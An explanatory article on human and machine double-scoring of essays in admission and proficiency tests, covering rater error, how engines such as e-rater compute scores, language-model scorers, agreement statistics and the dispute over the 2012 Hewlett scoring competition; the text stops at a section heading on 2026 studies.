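# Human and machine double-scoring of essays in high-stakes tests

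## What is double-scoring, and what arrangements does it cover?

Double-scoring means that two scorers score the same essay without seeing each other's scores. Originally both scorers were people. Since 1999 some large testing programs have replaced one of them with an automated scoring engine, a program trained on essays that people have scored. If the two scores differ by too much, another person reads the essay. Double-scoring is used mainly in high-stakes tests, whose results affect decisions such as university admission. Two American examples are the GRE (Graduate Record Examinations), which graduate schools use, and the GMAT (Graduate Management Admission Test), which business schools use.

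### From prompt to score

Test takers write in response to a prompt, a short text that sets the task. The 2005 GMAT had two prompts, with 30 minutes for each. One asked for a position on an issue, with reasons drawn from experience or reading, and the other asked for a critique of the reasoning in a brief argument (Rudner, Garcia and Welch, 2005, *An Evaluation of IntelliMetric Essay Scoring System*). Neither prompt has a single right answer, so someone has to judge the essays instead of scoring them with an answer key.

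Trained raters score essays using a rubric, a written description of what an essay must do to earn each score. On most large admission tests, they score holistically, giving one number for the essay's overall quality instead of adding up separate marks for spelling, organisation and other features. For the GRE, Educational Testing Service (ETS) has raters use a six-point holistic scale and reports a single writing score from 0 to 6 in half-point steps.

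Rubrics exist because good readers disagree without them. In a study published in 1961, Paul Diederich and his colleagues at ETS gave 300 student papers to 53 distinguished readers with no scoring criteria, and the readers agreed poorly. They fell into schools of thought. One of the two most sharply defined schools valued ideas, and the other valued mechanics.

A rubric alone does not remove the disagreement, so programs also train their raters. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), an ETS manual for tasks in which candidates produce their own answers, sets out the usual steps. Test developers write the rubric and collect sample essays, with notes on why each earned its score. New raters study these and take a qualifying test. Once raters start work, supervisors give them essays whose scores a committee has already agreed on and compare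 the results. ETS (2010) warns that raters who know the subject still need training in the procedures for the particular test. GRE raters also go through calibration, which *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) describes as a control on rater drift, the change over time in how a rater applies the rubric.

### Rater error and reliability

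Trained raters still make several recognisable kinds of mistake. The guest editorial *Rater effects* defines severity as scoring consistently lower than other raters or a benchmark (leniency is the opposite), and describes it as the most pervasive and damaging fault. Central tendency means bunching scores around the middle of the scale. Halo means giving similar marks on criteria that have little to do with each other, typically because one general impression influences them all. Raters can also be inconsistent, scoring one essay too high and the next too low, with no overall direction.

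Suppose a committee of experts has agreed on scores for five essays, and three raters then score them:

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Severe rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Bunching rater | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Inconsistent rater | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The severe rater ranks the essays correctly but gives every one the wrong score. The other two raters have the right average, so a supervisor who checked only averages would approve both.

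Reliability is the extent to which a candidate's score would stay the same with other raters, with other prompts or on another day. It is low in the example, where essay 4 gets a 4 or a 6 depending on the rater. Averaging two raters' scores helps because separate errors partly cancel. The severe rater's 4 and the inconsistent rater's 6 average to 5, which is the committee's score. But the severe rater and the bunching rater both give essay 4 a 4, so averaging their scores doesn't correct the error, and double-scoring can't reveal an error that both scorers share.

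*E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) reports that a single prompt with a single reader did not produce reliable scores for ETS, so ETS used at least two essays and at least two readers for each. On the GRE at that time, two raters scored each essay separately. ETS averaged their scores unless they differed by more than one point, in which case a third rater read the essay. The one-point limit is called a discrepancy threshold, and the extra human scoring required when two scores differ by more than that is called adjudication.

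Programs differ in what they do with the third score. If the first two raters give an essay 3 and 5 and an experienced third rater gives it 5, a program that averages all three scores gets 4.33, while one that keeps only the third rater's score gets 5. McCaffrey and colleagues caution that discarding the outlying score is not always wise, and they average all three scores in the fictitious testing program they use as a running example.

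### Why programs brought in a machine

Having two people read every essay is expensive, and few essays need a third reading. In the GMAT sample that Rudner and colleagues examined, covering six prompts, two human raters gave the same score to between 54% and 62% of essays and came within a point of each other on 94% to 98%. Slightly more than 4% of the scores needed adjudication. The second reading still makes the average score more reliable for the other 96%, but it is an expensive way to catch bad scores. Monaghan and Bridgeman describe ETS bringing a "small army of educators" to one place to read essays, with candidates paying for the readers' time and travel through their registration fees.

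Consistency was the other motive. An engine gives an essay the same score every time unless its scoring model changes. McCaffrey and colleagues point out that human raters may score the same essay differently at different times.

The idea goes back to Ellis Page, who taught high-school English in the early 1950s. He told Viadero (*Making the Grade*, 1995) that, unlike the mathematics teachers, he had a box of papers to grade on weekends. In December 1964, he began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut. His 1967 paper, *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, describes the first trial. At least four teachers judged each of 272 school essays, clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program weighted thirty countable features, such as the number of commas and the average word length, to predict the teachers' judgments. Page then applied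 weights derived from one set of essays to 138 essays by other students. Under the heading "Which One is the Computer?", he printed the correlations among four teachers and the computer without saying which was which. A correlation of 1 means that two judges rank and space the essays identically, and 0 means no linear relation. No two judges correlated above .61. The computer did blend in, but this was fairly easy because the teachers agreed only loosely with one another.

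Operational use came three decades later. Burstein, Braden-Harder and colleagues (1998), in *Computer Analysis of Essay Content for Automated Score Prediction*, presented a prototype of ETS's engine, e-rater, built for GMAT essays. The council that owns the GMAT adopted e-rater in 1999. According to Rudner and colleagues, whose evaluation the council published, this made the GMAT the first large-scale assessment to use automated essay scoring. For each new prompt, two people scored the first essays. Once there were enough essays, developers built a scoring model for the prompt, and if the model was acceptable, the engine replaced one of the two people. In January 2006 the GMAT switched to a rival engine, IntelliMetric.

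The evidence for the GRE date is weaker. PowerScore, a test-preparation company, says on its blog that ETS has used e-rater on GRE essays since 2008, and that as of 2015 e-rater's score served only as a check on the human score.

### Six arrangements

"Human and machine scoring" can mean several arrangements, which differ in what information each scorer has, the order in which they score, and whose score the candidate receives.

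| Arrangement | Who sees what, and when | What brings in another person | Whose score the candidate gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | Two raters score separately; neither sees the other's score | A gap above the discrepancy threshold | The raters', usually averaged |
| Human plus machine check score | One rater and the engine score separately; the program compares the scores afterwards | A gap above the threshold | The rater's, or the average of two raters after a discrepancy; never the engine's |
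| Human plus contributory score | One rater and the engine score separately; the program compares the scores and then combines them | A gap above the threshold | An average, sometimes weighted, of human and machine scores |
| Machine-first with a human sample | The engine scores every essay; people then score a sample or the flagged cases | Selection for the sample, or a flag | The engine's for most essays; a person's where the program's rules let a human score replace it |
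| Machine only | The engine scores every essay; no person scores it for the result | Nothing, apart from filters for unusual responses | The engine's |
| A tool that shows a teacher a proposed grade | The engine goes first; the teacher sees its grade before settling on one | Nothing; the teacher is already there | The teacher's, after accepting or changing the proposal |

The first three arrangements are double-scoring in the full sense. Machine-first scoring counts as double-scoring only for essays that a person also scores without having seen the engine's score.

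Check scores and contributory scores are easy to confuse because the readings are the same and only the arithmetic afterwards differs. Suppose a second rater reads the essay only when the first rater and the engine differ by more than one point. If the rater gives 4 and the engine gives 5, a check score is used only to confirm that the rater's score is about right, so the candidate gets 4. A contributory score with equal weight raises the result to 4.5. If the rater gives 3 and the engine gives 5, a second rater reads the essay and, in this example, gives 4. Under the check-score model as Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) define it, the candidate gets the average of the two human scores, 3.5. A testing program that averages all three scores reports 4.

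Researchers describe these arrangements loosely. Rudner and colleagues write that the GMAT's engine "can be viewed as a check on the human rater". But Siegert and Guo, in *Assessing the Reliability of GMAT Analytical Writing Assessment*, describe a procedure that averages the ratings, including any from an engine, which makes the GMAT's machine score contributory. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) later argued for a contributory approach on the GRE.

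Monaghan and Bridgeman report an early comparison of these options, on 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing section twice. The yardstick was each person's score from one sitting, based on at least four human ratings. Bridgeman then asked how often a score from the other sitting, put together in different ways, fell within half a point of it:

| Scoring of each essay in the other sitting | Within half a point |
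|---|---|
| One human | 72.9% |
| One human, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% |
| Two humans | 76.6% |
| One human plus e-rater, combined | 77.7% |

The check called for a second human reading about 15% of the time, so it recovered most of the benefit of a second rater with roughly 1.15 human readings per essay instead of two. But the best and worst arrangements differed by less than five percentage points, and even with two human raters, scores were off by more than half a point for nearly a quarter of the candidates, presumably in part because people write better on some days than on others. ETS developed the engine it was testing, but the scores used as the benchmark came entirely from human raters, which if anything should have favoured the all-human arrangement.

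Even if combining the scores did best, a program might have reason to use the machine score only as a check. McCaffrey and colleagues note that human ratings may match the construct (the ability the test is meant to measure, here writing) better than an engine's do. They would expect a program to prefer contributory scoring where the evidence for the engine is good, and to use the machine score as a check where the evidence is less clear.

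An engine differs from a second human rater in more than cost. When a testing program assigns essays to raters at random, differences between two raters' scores are related to the kind of person who wrote the essay only by chance. Differences between a rater's scores and an engine's can be related to it systematically, because an engine may give systematically higher scores to some kinds of writing. Developers also train engines on human scores, so any severity or bias that the human raters share passes into the engine, and comparing the two scores will not reveal it.

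Unusual essays are a further problem when some essays are scored only by machine. McCaffrey and colleagues note that human raters can spot certain kinds of unusual essay that standard scoring models may miss, so a machine-only program needs separate software to detect them and evidence that the software works. They also advise such programs to have people score a sample of essays. Those scores are used to check the engine and need not affect anyone's result, whereas in machine-first scoring a person's score for a flagged essay may replace the engine's.

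The proposed-grade tool, the last arrangement in the table, comes more from the classroom than from the testing industry. The teacher sees the engine's score before choosing a grade, so if the two match, nobody can tell whether the teacher independently agreed with the engine or went along with it. This makes it different from human plus machine scoring, although a person and an engine handle the essay in both. Not every classroom product works this way. ETS describes Criterion as running on the same e-rater engine as the GRE and giving students comments on errors and structure, which they can use with their instructor's feedback when they revise.

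## How does a scoring engine turn an essay into a number?

ETS's e-rater works much like Page's program of the 1960s. It measures features of the text, such as the number of errors per word, and puts the measurements into a formula that predicts the score a trained rater would give.

Page and a colleague later distinguished "trins", the intrinsic qualities a rater cares about, from "proxes", the approximations a program can measure. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2*, borrow the distinction and acknowledge that scoring engines do not read or understand essays as people do.

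### Collecting scored essays

Early versions of e-rater used a separate model for each prompt, and each model needed at least 500 human-scored essays, according to Attali and Burstein's *Automated Essay Scoring With E-rater V.2.0* (2004). ETS fitted each model to at least 265 of these essays and tested it on the rest. The test essays must be new to the model because a formula with many features can fit chance patterns in its training essays that won't recur in others.

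Version 2 allowed one model for all the prompts in a testing program. ETS reasoned that a 5% error rate means the same thing whatever the topic, and that raters use one rubric for all the prompts. In the 2006 data for 64 prompts, the shared models agreed with human raters about as well as the prompt-specific ones. But *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores* (Barkaoui and Woodworth, 2023) cites research from 2012 in which prompt-specific models did better on GRE and TOEFL essays.

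### Computing the features

The 2006 version of e-rater has ten features. Four of them are error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics (such as spelling) and style. The program divides the number of errors by the number of words, so an essay doesn't lose marks just for being long. To find grammar errors, it looks for pairs of neighbouring words and parts of speech that are much rarer in edited text than chance would predict.

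Two features describe structure. Both use labels from another program, trained on essays annotated by people, which marks stretches of text as introduction, thesis, main idea, supporting idea or conclusion. For the first feature, e-rater compares the labelled essay with a five-paragraph essay that has an introduction, three main points with support for each, and a conclusion. A fourth main point earns no extra credit. The second feature is the average length of the labelled stretches.

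Two features measure how rare and how long the words are. The remaining two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of essays at each score level. Each word gets a weight that rises with its frequency in the essay and falls with the number of training essays that contain it, so a word that appears in every essay gets a weight of zero. To measure similarity, the program then calculates a cosine, which here runs from 0 (no weighted words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). One feature is the score level that the essay most resembles, and the other is how closely it resembles the top level. On average these two made up only 15% of the total weight in the 2006 models. Organisation and development generally had the highest weights.

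### Fitting the weights and scoring a new essay

Regression, a statistical method, finds the weights that bring the formula's output as close as possible to the human scores in the training set. If essays with one more unit of organisation, but otherwise alike, score half a point higher on average, organisation gets a weight of half a point per unit. The unit is usually a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the training essays spread around their average.

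The following example uses a six-point scale and four features. All its numbers are invented.

| Feature | Training average | Standard deviation | New essay | Standard deviations from average | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words | 4 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Expected parts of the argument found, out of 8 | 5 | 2 | 7 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Average word length, in letters | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.25 | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
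| Similarity to the prompt, 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

If the average human score in the training set is 3.5, the new essay's score is 3.5 + 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 4.6, which rounds to 5.

Developers choose the rounding rule. Early e-rater versions rounded at the half point. For version 2, ETS searched for the cutoffs that gave the highest exact agreement with human scores. If that search had set the cutoff between 4 and 5 at 4.7, this essay would have received a 4.

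Regression also produces scores that bunch around the middle more than human scores do, because the features explain only part of the variation in human scores. ETS therefore rescaled e-rater's scores to match the average and spread of a single human rater's. Attali and Burstein acknowledge that agreement would generally have been higher without this step, but they wanted the scores of an engine used as a second rater to vary as much as a human's.

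A formula like this lets strengths make up for weaknesses without limit. If the essay in the example had 8 errors per 100 words instead of 2, it would lose 0.9 points and finish on 3.7, which still rounds to 4. A rater who caps essays with that many errors at 3 would give it a 3. Ramineni and Williamson (2018) concluded in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* that GRE raters appeared to use conditional rules of this kind, while e-rater added up weighted features.

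### Which features stand for which parts of the rubric

The TOEFL, ETS's English test for people applying to universities and for other uses, has had two extended writing tasks since January 2026, an email and a contribution to an academic discussion. (Its engine's scores are not just a check on the rater's.) Manna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual*, match lines from each rubric with examples of the features that the engine uses. For the email task, the match looks like this:

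| Rubric area | Example features | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Content: elaboration that serves the purpose of the email | Number of sentences; discourse coherence; similarity to the question prompt | Weak. Two sentences can elaborate a request better than six. |
| Variety of syntax and vocabulary | Sentence variety; word frequency; correctness of collocations (words that normally go together, such as "make a decision") | Fairly close, though a rare word may be the wrong word. |
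| Social conventions: politeness, register, organisation | Politeness indicators, such as modal verbs and hedge words | Partial. "Could" and "perhaps" often soften a request, but a rude email can contain both. |
| Accuracy | Errors in grammar, word use, spelling and punctuation | Close, as far as the software finds the errors. |

ETS did not make the judgements in the last column. The academic discussion task uses the same three example features for content, although its rubric asks for relevant and well-elaborated explanations. Similarity to the prompt is some evidence of relevance, but the number of sentences is evidence of elaboration only because people with more to say tend to write more.

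E-rater scores on the older TOEFL tasks correlated strongly with essay length. Barkaoui and Woodworth studied 192 practice essays by 48 Chinese high-school students, who wrote on the same two tasks before and after nine months of English classes. E-rater's scores correlated with word count at between .83 and .89. They also correlated with most of the ratings that people gave for qualities such as coherence and argument. Once the researchers controlled for length, most of those correlations were no longer statistically significant, including the one with argument quality. Each comparison included only 48 essays, so the study could easily have missed modest relationships. People's ratings also rose with length. For argument quality, the correlation was .57 on one occasion and .59 on the other.

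### Why the engine inherits human habits

If the raters are all too severe, the engine's scores will be too low, because regression treats the raters' scores as correct. A shared error of half a point would lower the starting value in the invented example from 3.5 to 3.0, and every new essay would score half a point lower. Testing on the held-back essays wouldn't expose the error because the same raters scored those too. The weights can also reflect the raters' habits. Ben-Simon and Bennett's *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* describes regression weights as optimal for predicting the scores of one particular group of readers. If those readers favored long words, word length would get a larger weight.

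The engine reproduces only some of the human raters' faults. One-off mistakes largely cancel out over hundreds of essays, and a habit unrelated to any feature the engine measures does not affect its weights. For example, a rater's fondness for moving personal stories would probably have little effect on a model built on error rates and word length.

Length is the clearest example of a feature that human scores reward. In the 2004 data, its correlation with the average human score ranged from .71 to .83 across ten groups of essays, and an unconstrained regression gave it a large weight. ETS instead set the weight by hand. On GMAT issue essays, raising the weight from zero to 20% of the total improved kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, from .42 to .46 in one version of the model, and larger weights brought no further gain. Attali and Burstein note in the 2006 paper that an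 engine that counted only words could agree with raters almost as well as raters agree with one another, but would clearly not be a valid measure of writing.

They also argue that version 2 depends on human scores only to a limited extent, because its developers choose the features in advance and experts can set the weights. Scores from a fixed set of weights agreed with raters' scores about as well as scores from freshly fitted weights. But ETS got the fixed set by averaging weights from regressions on human scores, and it also matched the average and spread of the engine's scores to those of human raters. If the raters were all too harsh, the engine's scores would still be too low.

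The fitted relationships hold only for writing that resembles the training essays. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) found that e-rater tended to score machine-written essays higher than human raters did. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, an article for ETS, explains that good grammar and organisation usually accompany good reasoning in human writing, so the engine can use the language as indirect evidence of the reasoning. Generative AI can produce good language without good reasoning. Hao considers this mainly a problem for unsupervised writing, since a supervised test can restrict access to such tools.

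### Neural networks and large language models

A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable weights. It can take in the text itself, so developers don't have to define each feature by hand. A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. They can then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on essays that people have scored, or they can skip that step, give the model the rubric and an essay, and ask for a score. For example, one set of instructions in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) includes the question, a holistic rubric and a request for a score from 0 to 4.

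Fine-tuned models have so far scored essays more accurately than models working from instructions alone. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) reviews the results using quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a version of kappa that penalises large gaps more than small ones and equals 1 when the scores match perfectly. GPT-3, working from instructions alone, reached a QWK of only 0.388 on 12,100 TOEFL essays, and adding conventional language features to its scores raised that to 0.605. In a different study, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached 0.78 and beat the more capable GPT-4 working from instructions under the same conditions. That study used just 480 essays on two prompts, and its best model was fine-tuned on a single prompt. All these models are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to what a 2026 model could do with a rubric, but they show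 that a stronger model without scored examples can be less accurate than a weaker one that has them.

A model's instructions also affect its scores. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) tested four small models and found that splitting the rubric into separate traits helped most. The largest model got the full benefit only when the researchers rescaled the trait scores using the lowest and highest in the batch. In a real test, a candidate's score would then depend on the other essays in the batch. Using a scale fixed in advance kept most of the gain.

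Scores from neural engines are harder to explain. In the invented regression, anyone can see that errors added 0.3 points, but the individual weights of a neural network have no such plain meaning. A language model can write a justification for its score, but that justification is also generated text and may not reflect what produced the score.

A regression formula stays the same until someone edits it, but scores from an outside company's language model may shift when the company updates the model, and they can also shift when the instructions change. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that agreement is specific to the model, the instructions and the institution. Evidence gathered for one version therefore can't simply be applied to the next. Keeping a frozen copy of a fine-tuned model avoids unannounced changes, but the testing program must repeat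 its checks whenever it replaces the copy.

The Duolingo English Test, taken online at home, openly uses a language model in its scoring. Duolingo's *DET technical manual* (2025) lists a coherence feature, a rating from 0 to 6 predicted by a language model that Duolingo fine-tuned on experts' ratings. To measure relevance, the engine compares embeddings of the prompt and the response, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. Other features are countable, such as the share of advanced words. On its blog, Duolingo says it combines the features in a model trained to replicate human scoring. Developers can therefore trace how much the coherence rating added to a score, but not why the language model gave that rating. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) goes further and classes Duolingo's scorers as based on large language models. It also says that scorers of this type in live tests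 are typically fine-tuned. Manna and colleagues' description of the TOEFL writing engine mentions features and training on human scores but no language model.

### Essays the engine should not score

Software usually checks whether an essay is suitable before the engine scores it. Hao lists the traditional reasons for flagging an essay: it is off-topic, unusually short or long, repetitive or memorised. The simplest checks are counts, which also catch blank responses. MY Access' *Types of Flagged Essays in the Portfolio with Samples and Solutions* (2026), a help page for a classroom writing program, defines "too short" as fewer than 50 words, fewer than three sentences, or no full stops. In one of its samples, a student gives an opinion about homework, with reasons, in a long run-on sentence. A person could follow the answer, but in MY Access the student has to revise and resubmit it.

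In a high-stakes test, the essay can go to a human rater instead. According to ETS's *e-rater Scoring Engine*, the software flags off-topic or inconsistent responses and sets them aside for review. In a 2014 ETS collection on the GRE, Powers, Burstein and colleagues report that later versions of e-rater also flag essays with a certain kind of repetition and send them to human raters without a machine score. That change followed research on fooling the engine.

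Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, found that some e-rater flags were more consistent than others at identifying responses that the engine would score differently from a person. On the TOEFL, a human rater scores a response when the engine has difficulty scoring it or its confidence in the score is low. Raters also review a random sample of responses, which can reveal problems that the flags weren't designed to catch.

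Duolingo handles such responses differently. Its *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026) explains that AI scores every answer and that off-topic, nearly empty or heavily repetitive answers receive very low scores. It mentions no human rater at this point. This difference matters most when the software wrongly flags a good but unusual essay, because sending the essay to a rater requires only one extra reading, while automatically giving it a very low score harms the candidate.

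## How well do machine scores agree with human scores, and for whom?

For essays not flagged as unusual, testing programs judge a scoring engine mainly by how closely its scores match those of trained raters. In many studies, an engine and a human rater agree about as closely as two human raters do. But the result can change with the measure of agreement, the score scale and the candidates.

### Four measures of agreement

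Exact agreement is the percentage of essays that get the same score from both scorers. Adjacent agreement is the percentage that get scores within one point of each other, usually including exact matches. Correlation, which Page used in the 1960s, can be a perfect 1 even if one scorer is always a point lower, but quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) drops in that case.

In this invented example, a rater and three engines score ten essays from 1 to 6:

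| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Bunching engine | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Full-range engine | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Constant engine | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The formula for QWK is:

$$\mathrm{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

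$O_{ij}$ is the share of essays to which the rater gave score $i$ and the engine gave score $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, which is the rater's share of $i$ multiplied by the engine's share of $j$. The numerator is therefore the average squared gap between the two scores for the same essay, and the denominator is the average squared gap expected if the engine's scores were shuffled at random among the essays. Squaring makes a two-point gap count four times as much as a one-point gap.

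The bunching engine differs from the rater by one point on four of the ten essays, so its average squared gap is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. The chance figure comes from comparing each rater score with all ten of the engine's scores. The average squared gap is 0.6 for a rater score of 4, 1.6 for a 3 or 5, and 4.6 for a 2 or 6. The rater gave four 4s, four scores of 3 or 5, and two of 2 or 6, so the chance figure is (4 × 0.6 + 4 × 1.6 + 2 × 4.6) ÷ 10 = 1.8. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.4 ÷ 1.8 = .78.

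| | Exact agreement | Adjacent agreement | Correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunching engine | 60% | 100% | .82 | .78 |
| Full-range engine | 60% | 100% | .83 | .83 |
| Constant engine | 40% | 80% | undefined | 0 |

The constant engine gets 80% adjacent agreement without using anything in the essays, because the rater gave eight of the ten a 3, 4 or 5. Shuffling the bunching engine's scores among the essays would still leave 74% of them, on average, within a point of the rater's. Shorter scales make the problem worse. On a scale from 0 to 2, an engine that gave every essay a 1 would have perfect adjacent agreement. The 94% to 98% adjacent agreement between human raters on the GMAT is therefore less impressive than it looks.

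The bunching engine and the full-range engine have the same exact agreement with human scores and nearly the same correlation. But the bunching engine gave the weakest essay a 3 instead of a 2 and the strongest a 5 instead of a 6, while the full-range engine scored both correctly and made its mistakes nearer the middle. The bunching engine has a lower QWK, but .78 would still meet the usual standard for an engine. Since most candidates score near the middle, an engine that rarely gives extreme scores is rarely far off. The candidates it gets wrong are the best and the worst, whom a test may exist mainly to identify.

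### The usual acceptance criteria

Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out five kinds of evidence that a testing program needs before it uses an engine. They are whether the engine suits the purpose of the test, how well its scores agree with human scores, how they relate to independent measures, whether the results hold across tasks and test forms, and what the consequences are for candidates overall and for subgroups. Agreement is the one with the best-known numerical limits. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, give the limits that are now in wide use:

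| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| QWK or correlation between engine and human scores | At least .70 |
| Loss of QWK compared with two human raters | Less than .10 |
| Difference between the average engine score and the average human score | Less than .15 standard deviations |

The .70 figure comes from the squared correlation. At a correlation of .70, the engine's scores account for about half of the variation in the human scores (.70 squared is .49).

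An engine can meet the minimum QWK of .70 with a human rater and still fail the check on how far its agreement falls below that between two human raters. If two raters reach a QWK of .82 and the engine reaches .71 with a rater, the engine passes the first check but fails the second, because its agreement is .11 lower. If the two raters reach only .74, the same engine passes both checks, because the difference is only .03.

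For subgroups of candidates, the usual limit on the difference between average machine and human scores is tighter, at .10 standard deviations. Programs need to check groups separately because the overall average can hide a large difference in one group. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of candidates, and an engine scores it half a standard deviation too high on average but matches the human average for everyone else. The overall difference is only .05 standard deviations, well within the overall limit.

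All three checks compare the engine with human scores that contain chance error. To allow for this, measurement researchers use the idea of a true score, the average score an essay would get from a very large number of raters. If two raters correlate at .75, an engine that predicted true scores perfectly would correlate at only about .87 (the square root of .75) with either of them. An engine can therefore agree with a rater more closely than a second rater does.

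Casabianca and colleagues found a case in which an engine agreed with a human rater more closely than a second rater did. The task, part of a school test of English proficiency, asked students to describe a picture and was scored from 0 to 2. Two raters' scores correlated at .82. The engine's scores correlated at .99 with the estimated true scores, which implies a correlation of about .90 with a single rater. The engine's scores contained less chance error than the second rater's, which doesn't mean it understood the descriptions better.

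They examined another measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE), which compares the engine with the true score directly:

$$\mathrm{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of }(M-T)^2}{\text{variance of }T}$$

PRMSE is 1 if the engine always gives the true score, and 0 if its predictions are no better than giving every essay the average score. The picture task had a PRMSE of .986. Another item had a PRMSE of .25, although its QWK was .86 and the average engine and human scores differed by .01 standard deviations. An engine could therefore pass the usual checks and still predict the true score poorly.

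Estimating PRMSE requires a sample of essays with more than one human rating, and only 568 of the 11,532 students in this dataset had such an essay. PRMSE also had no accepted threshold in 2023. But QWK can rise without the engine getting any better at telling good essays from bad. Casabianca and colleagues point out that rescaling the engine's scores to match the average and spread of the human scores maximises QWK.

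### The 2012 Hewlett competition

The best-known comparison of engines with human raters came from a competition funded by the Hewlett Foundation. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner reported the results for nine engines in April 2012. The organisers used 22,029 student responses from tests in six states and set aside 4,343 of them for the reported test. Shermis and Hamner concluded that engines could produce scores similar to human scores. Some press coverage went further, and *New Scientist* quoted a claim that the two sets of marks were "statistically identical".

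Les Perelman of MIT disputed this in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), the source of the figures below. The engine figures are medians across the nine engines, and the resolved score is the final human score that the engines had to match.

| Essay set | How the resolved score was set | QWK, two raters | QWK, engine and resolved score | Exact, two raters | Exact, engine and resolved score |
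|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of two raters | .73 | .78 | 64% | 44% |
| 2, ideas and style | First rater only | .80 | .70 | 76% | 68% |
| 2, grammar and spelling | First rater only | .76 | .66 | 73% | 66% |
| 3 | Higher of two raters | .77 | .72 | 72% | 69% |
| 4 | Higher of two raters | .85 | .76 | 76% | 65% |
| 5 | Higher of two raters | .74 | .81 | 59% | 68% |
| 6 | Higher of two raters | .74 | .76 | 63% | 64% |
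| 7 | Sum of two raters | .72 | .77 | 28% | 12% |
| 8 | Combined, sometimes with a third rater | .61 | .68 | 29% | 16% |

The median engine had higher quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) than the human raters in five rows, and the raters had higher QWK in four. The raters had higher exact agreement in all but two rows.

Perelman's main objection is that the two QWK columns measure agreement with different kinds of score. Each rater had to match one other person, while the engines usually had to match a score that combined two people's judgments. A combined score contains less chance error, so it is easier to match. In essay set 2 the resolved score was the first rater's, so the second rater and the engines had the same target. There the second rater had a higher QWK than all nine engines, for both scores. The median engine was ahead only in sets where the resolved score combined two ratings, as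 one would expect if the difference in targets explained some of its advantage.

Four essay sets, with 55% of the test responses, used the higher of the two raters' scores as the resolved score. Perelman argues that this helped the engines, because a program can learn to lean towards the higher score, while a rater working alone can't know that the higher score will count. In set 3, the two raters' scores averaged 1.79 and 1.73, and the resolved scores averaged 1.90. The engines' averages were between 1.84 and 1.95.

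Some of the exact-agreement figures probably favor the human raters over the engines. In sets 1 and 7 the resolved score was the sum of the raters' scores, so its scale was about twice as long as each rater's, and the engines had more ways to miss by a point. QWK also tends to rise with the number of score points, as Perelman notes, which is a reason not to compare the rows of the table with one another.

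He also counts 28 of 81 machine QWKs below .70, compared with one of nine for the human raters. Shermis and Hamner reported no significance tests, and Shermis later told a reporter that the engines' vendors had made this a condition. With nine engines, nine sets of scores and five measures, there were 405 machine results, so some would look good by luck.

Finally, Perelman criticises the essays themselves. In five of the eight sets, the average response was between about 99 and 173 words, roughly a paragraph, and the organisers had removed the paragraph breaks from the longer ones. Four sets tested reading or literary analysis, and their rubrics gave no credit for writing well.

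His evidence undermines the claim that the engines equalled human raters. It is weaker evidence that human raters are better in general, because the only fair comparison comes from one prompt and the 2012 engines are now out of date. Even so, the results show that an engine could often reach a QWK above .70 on short school responses.

State testing programs have since adopted the same measures. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, a technical report on the state's school tests, includes exact agreement and QWK among its metrics.

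### Language models in 2026

Most recent studies test how general-purpose language models grade from instructions, without training them on scored essays. Universities and schools can learn more from these studies about tools that teachers might use than about engines like e-rater. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested current or nearly current models.

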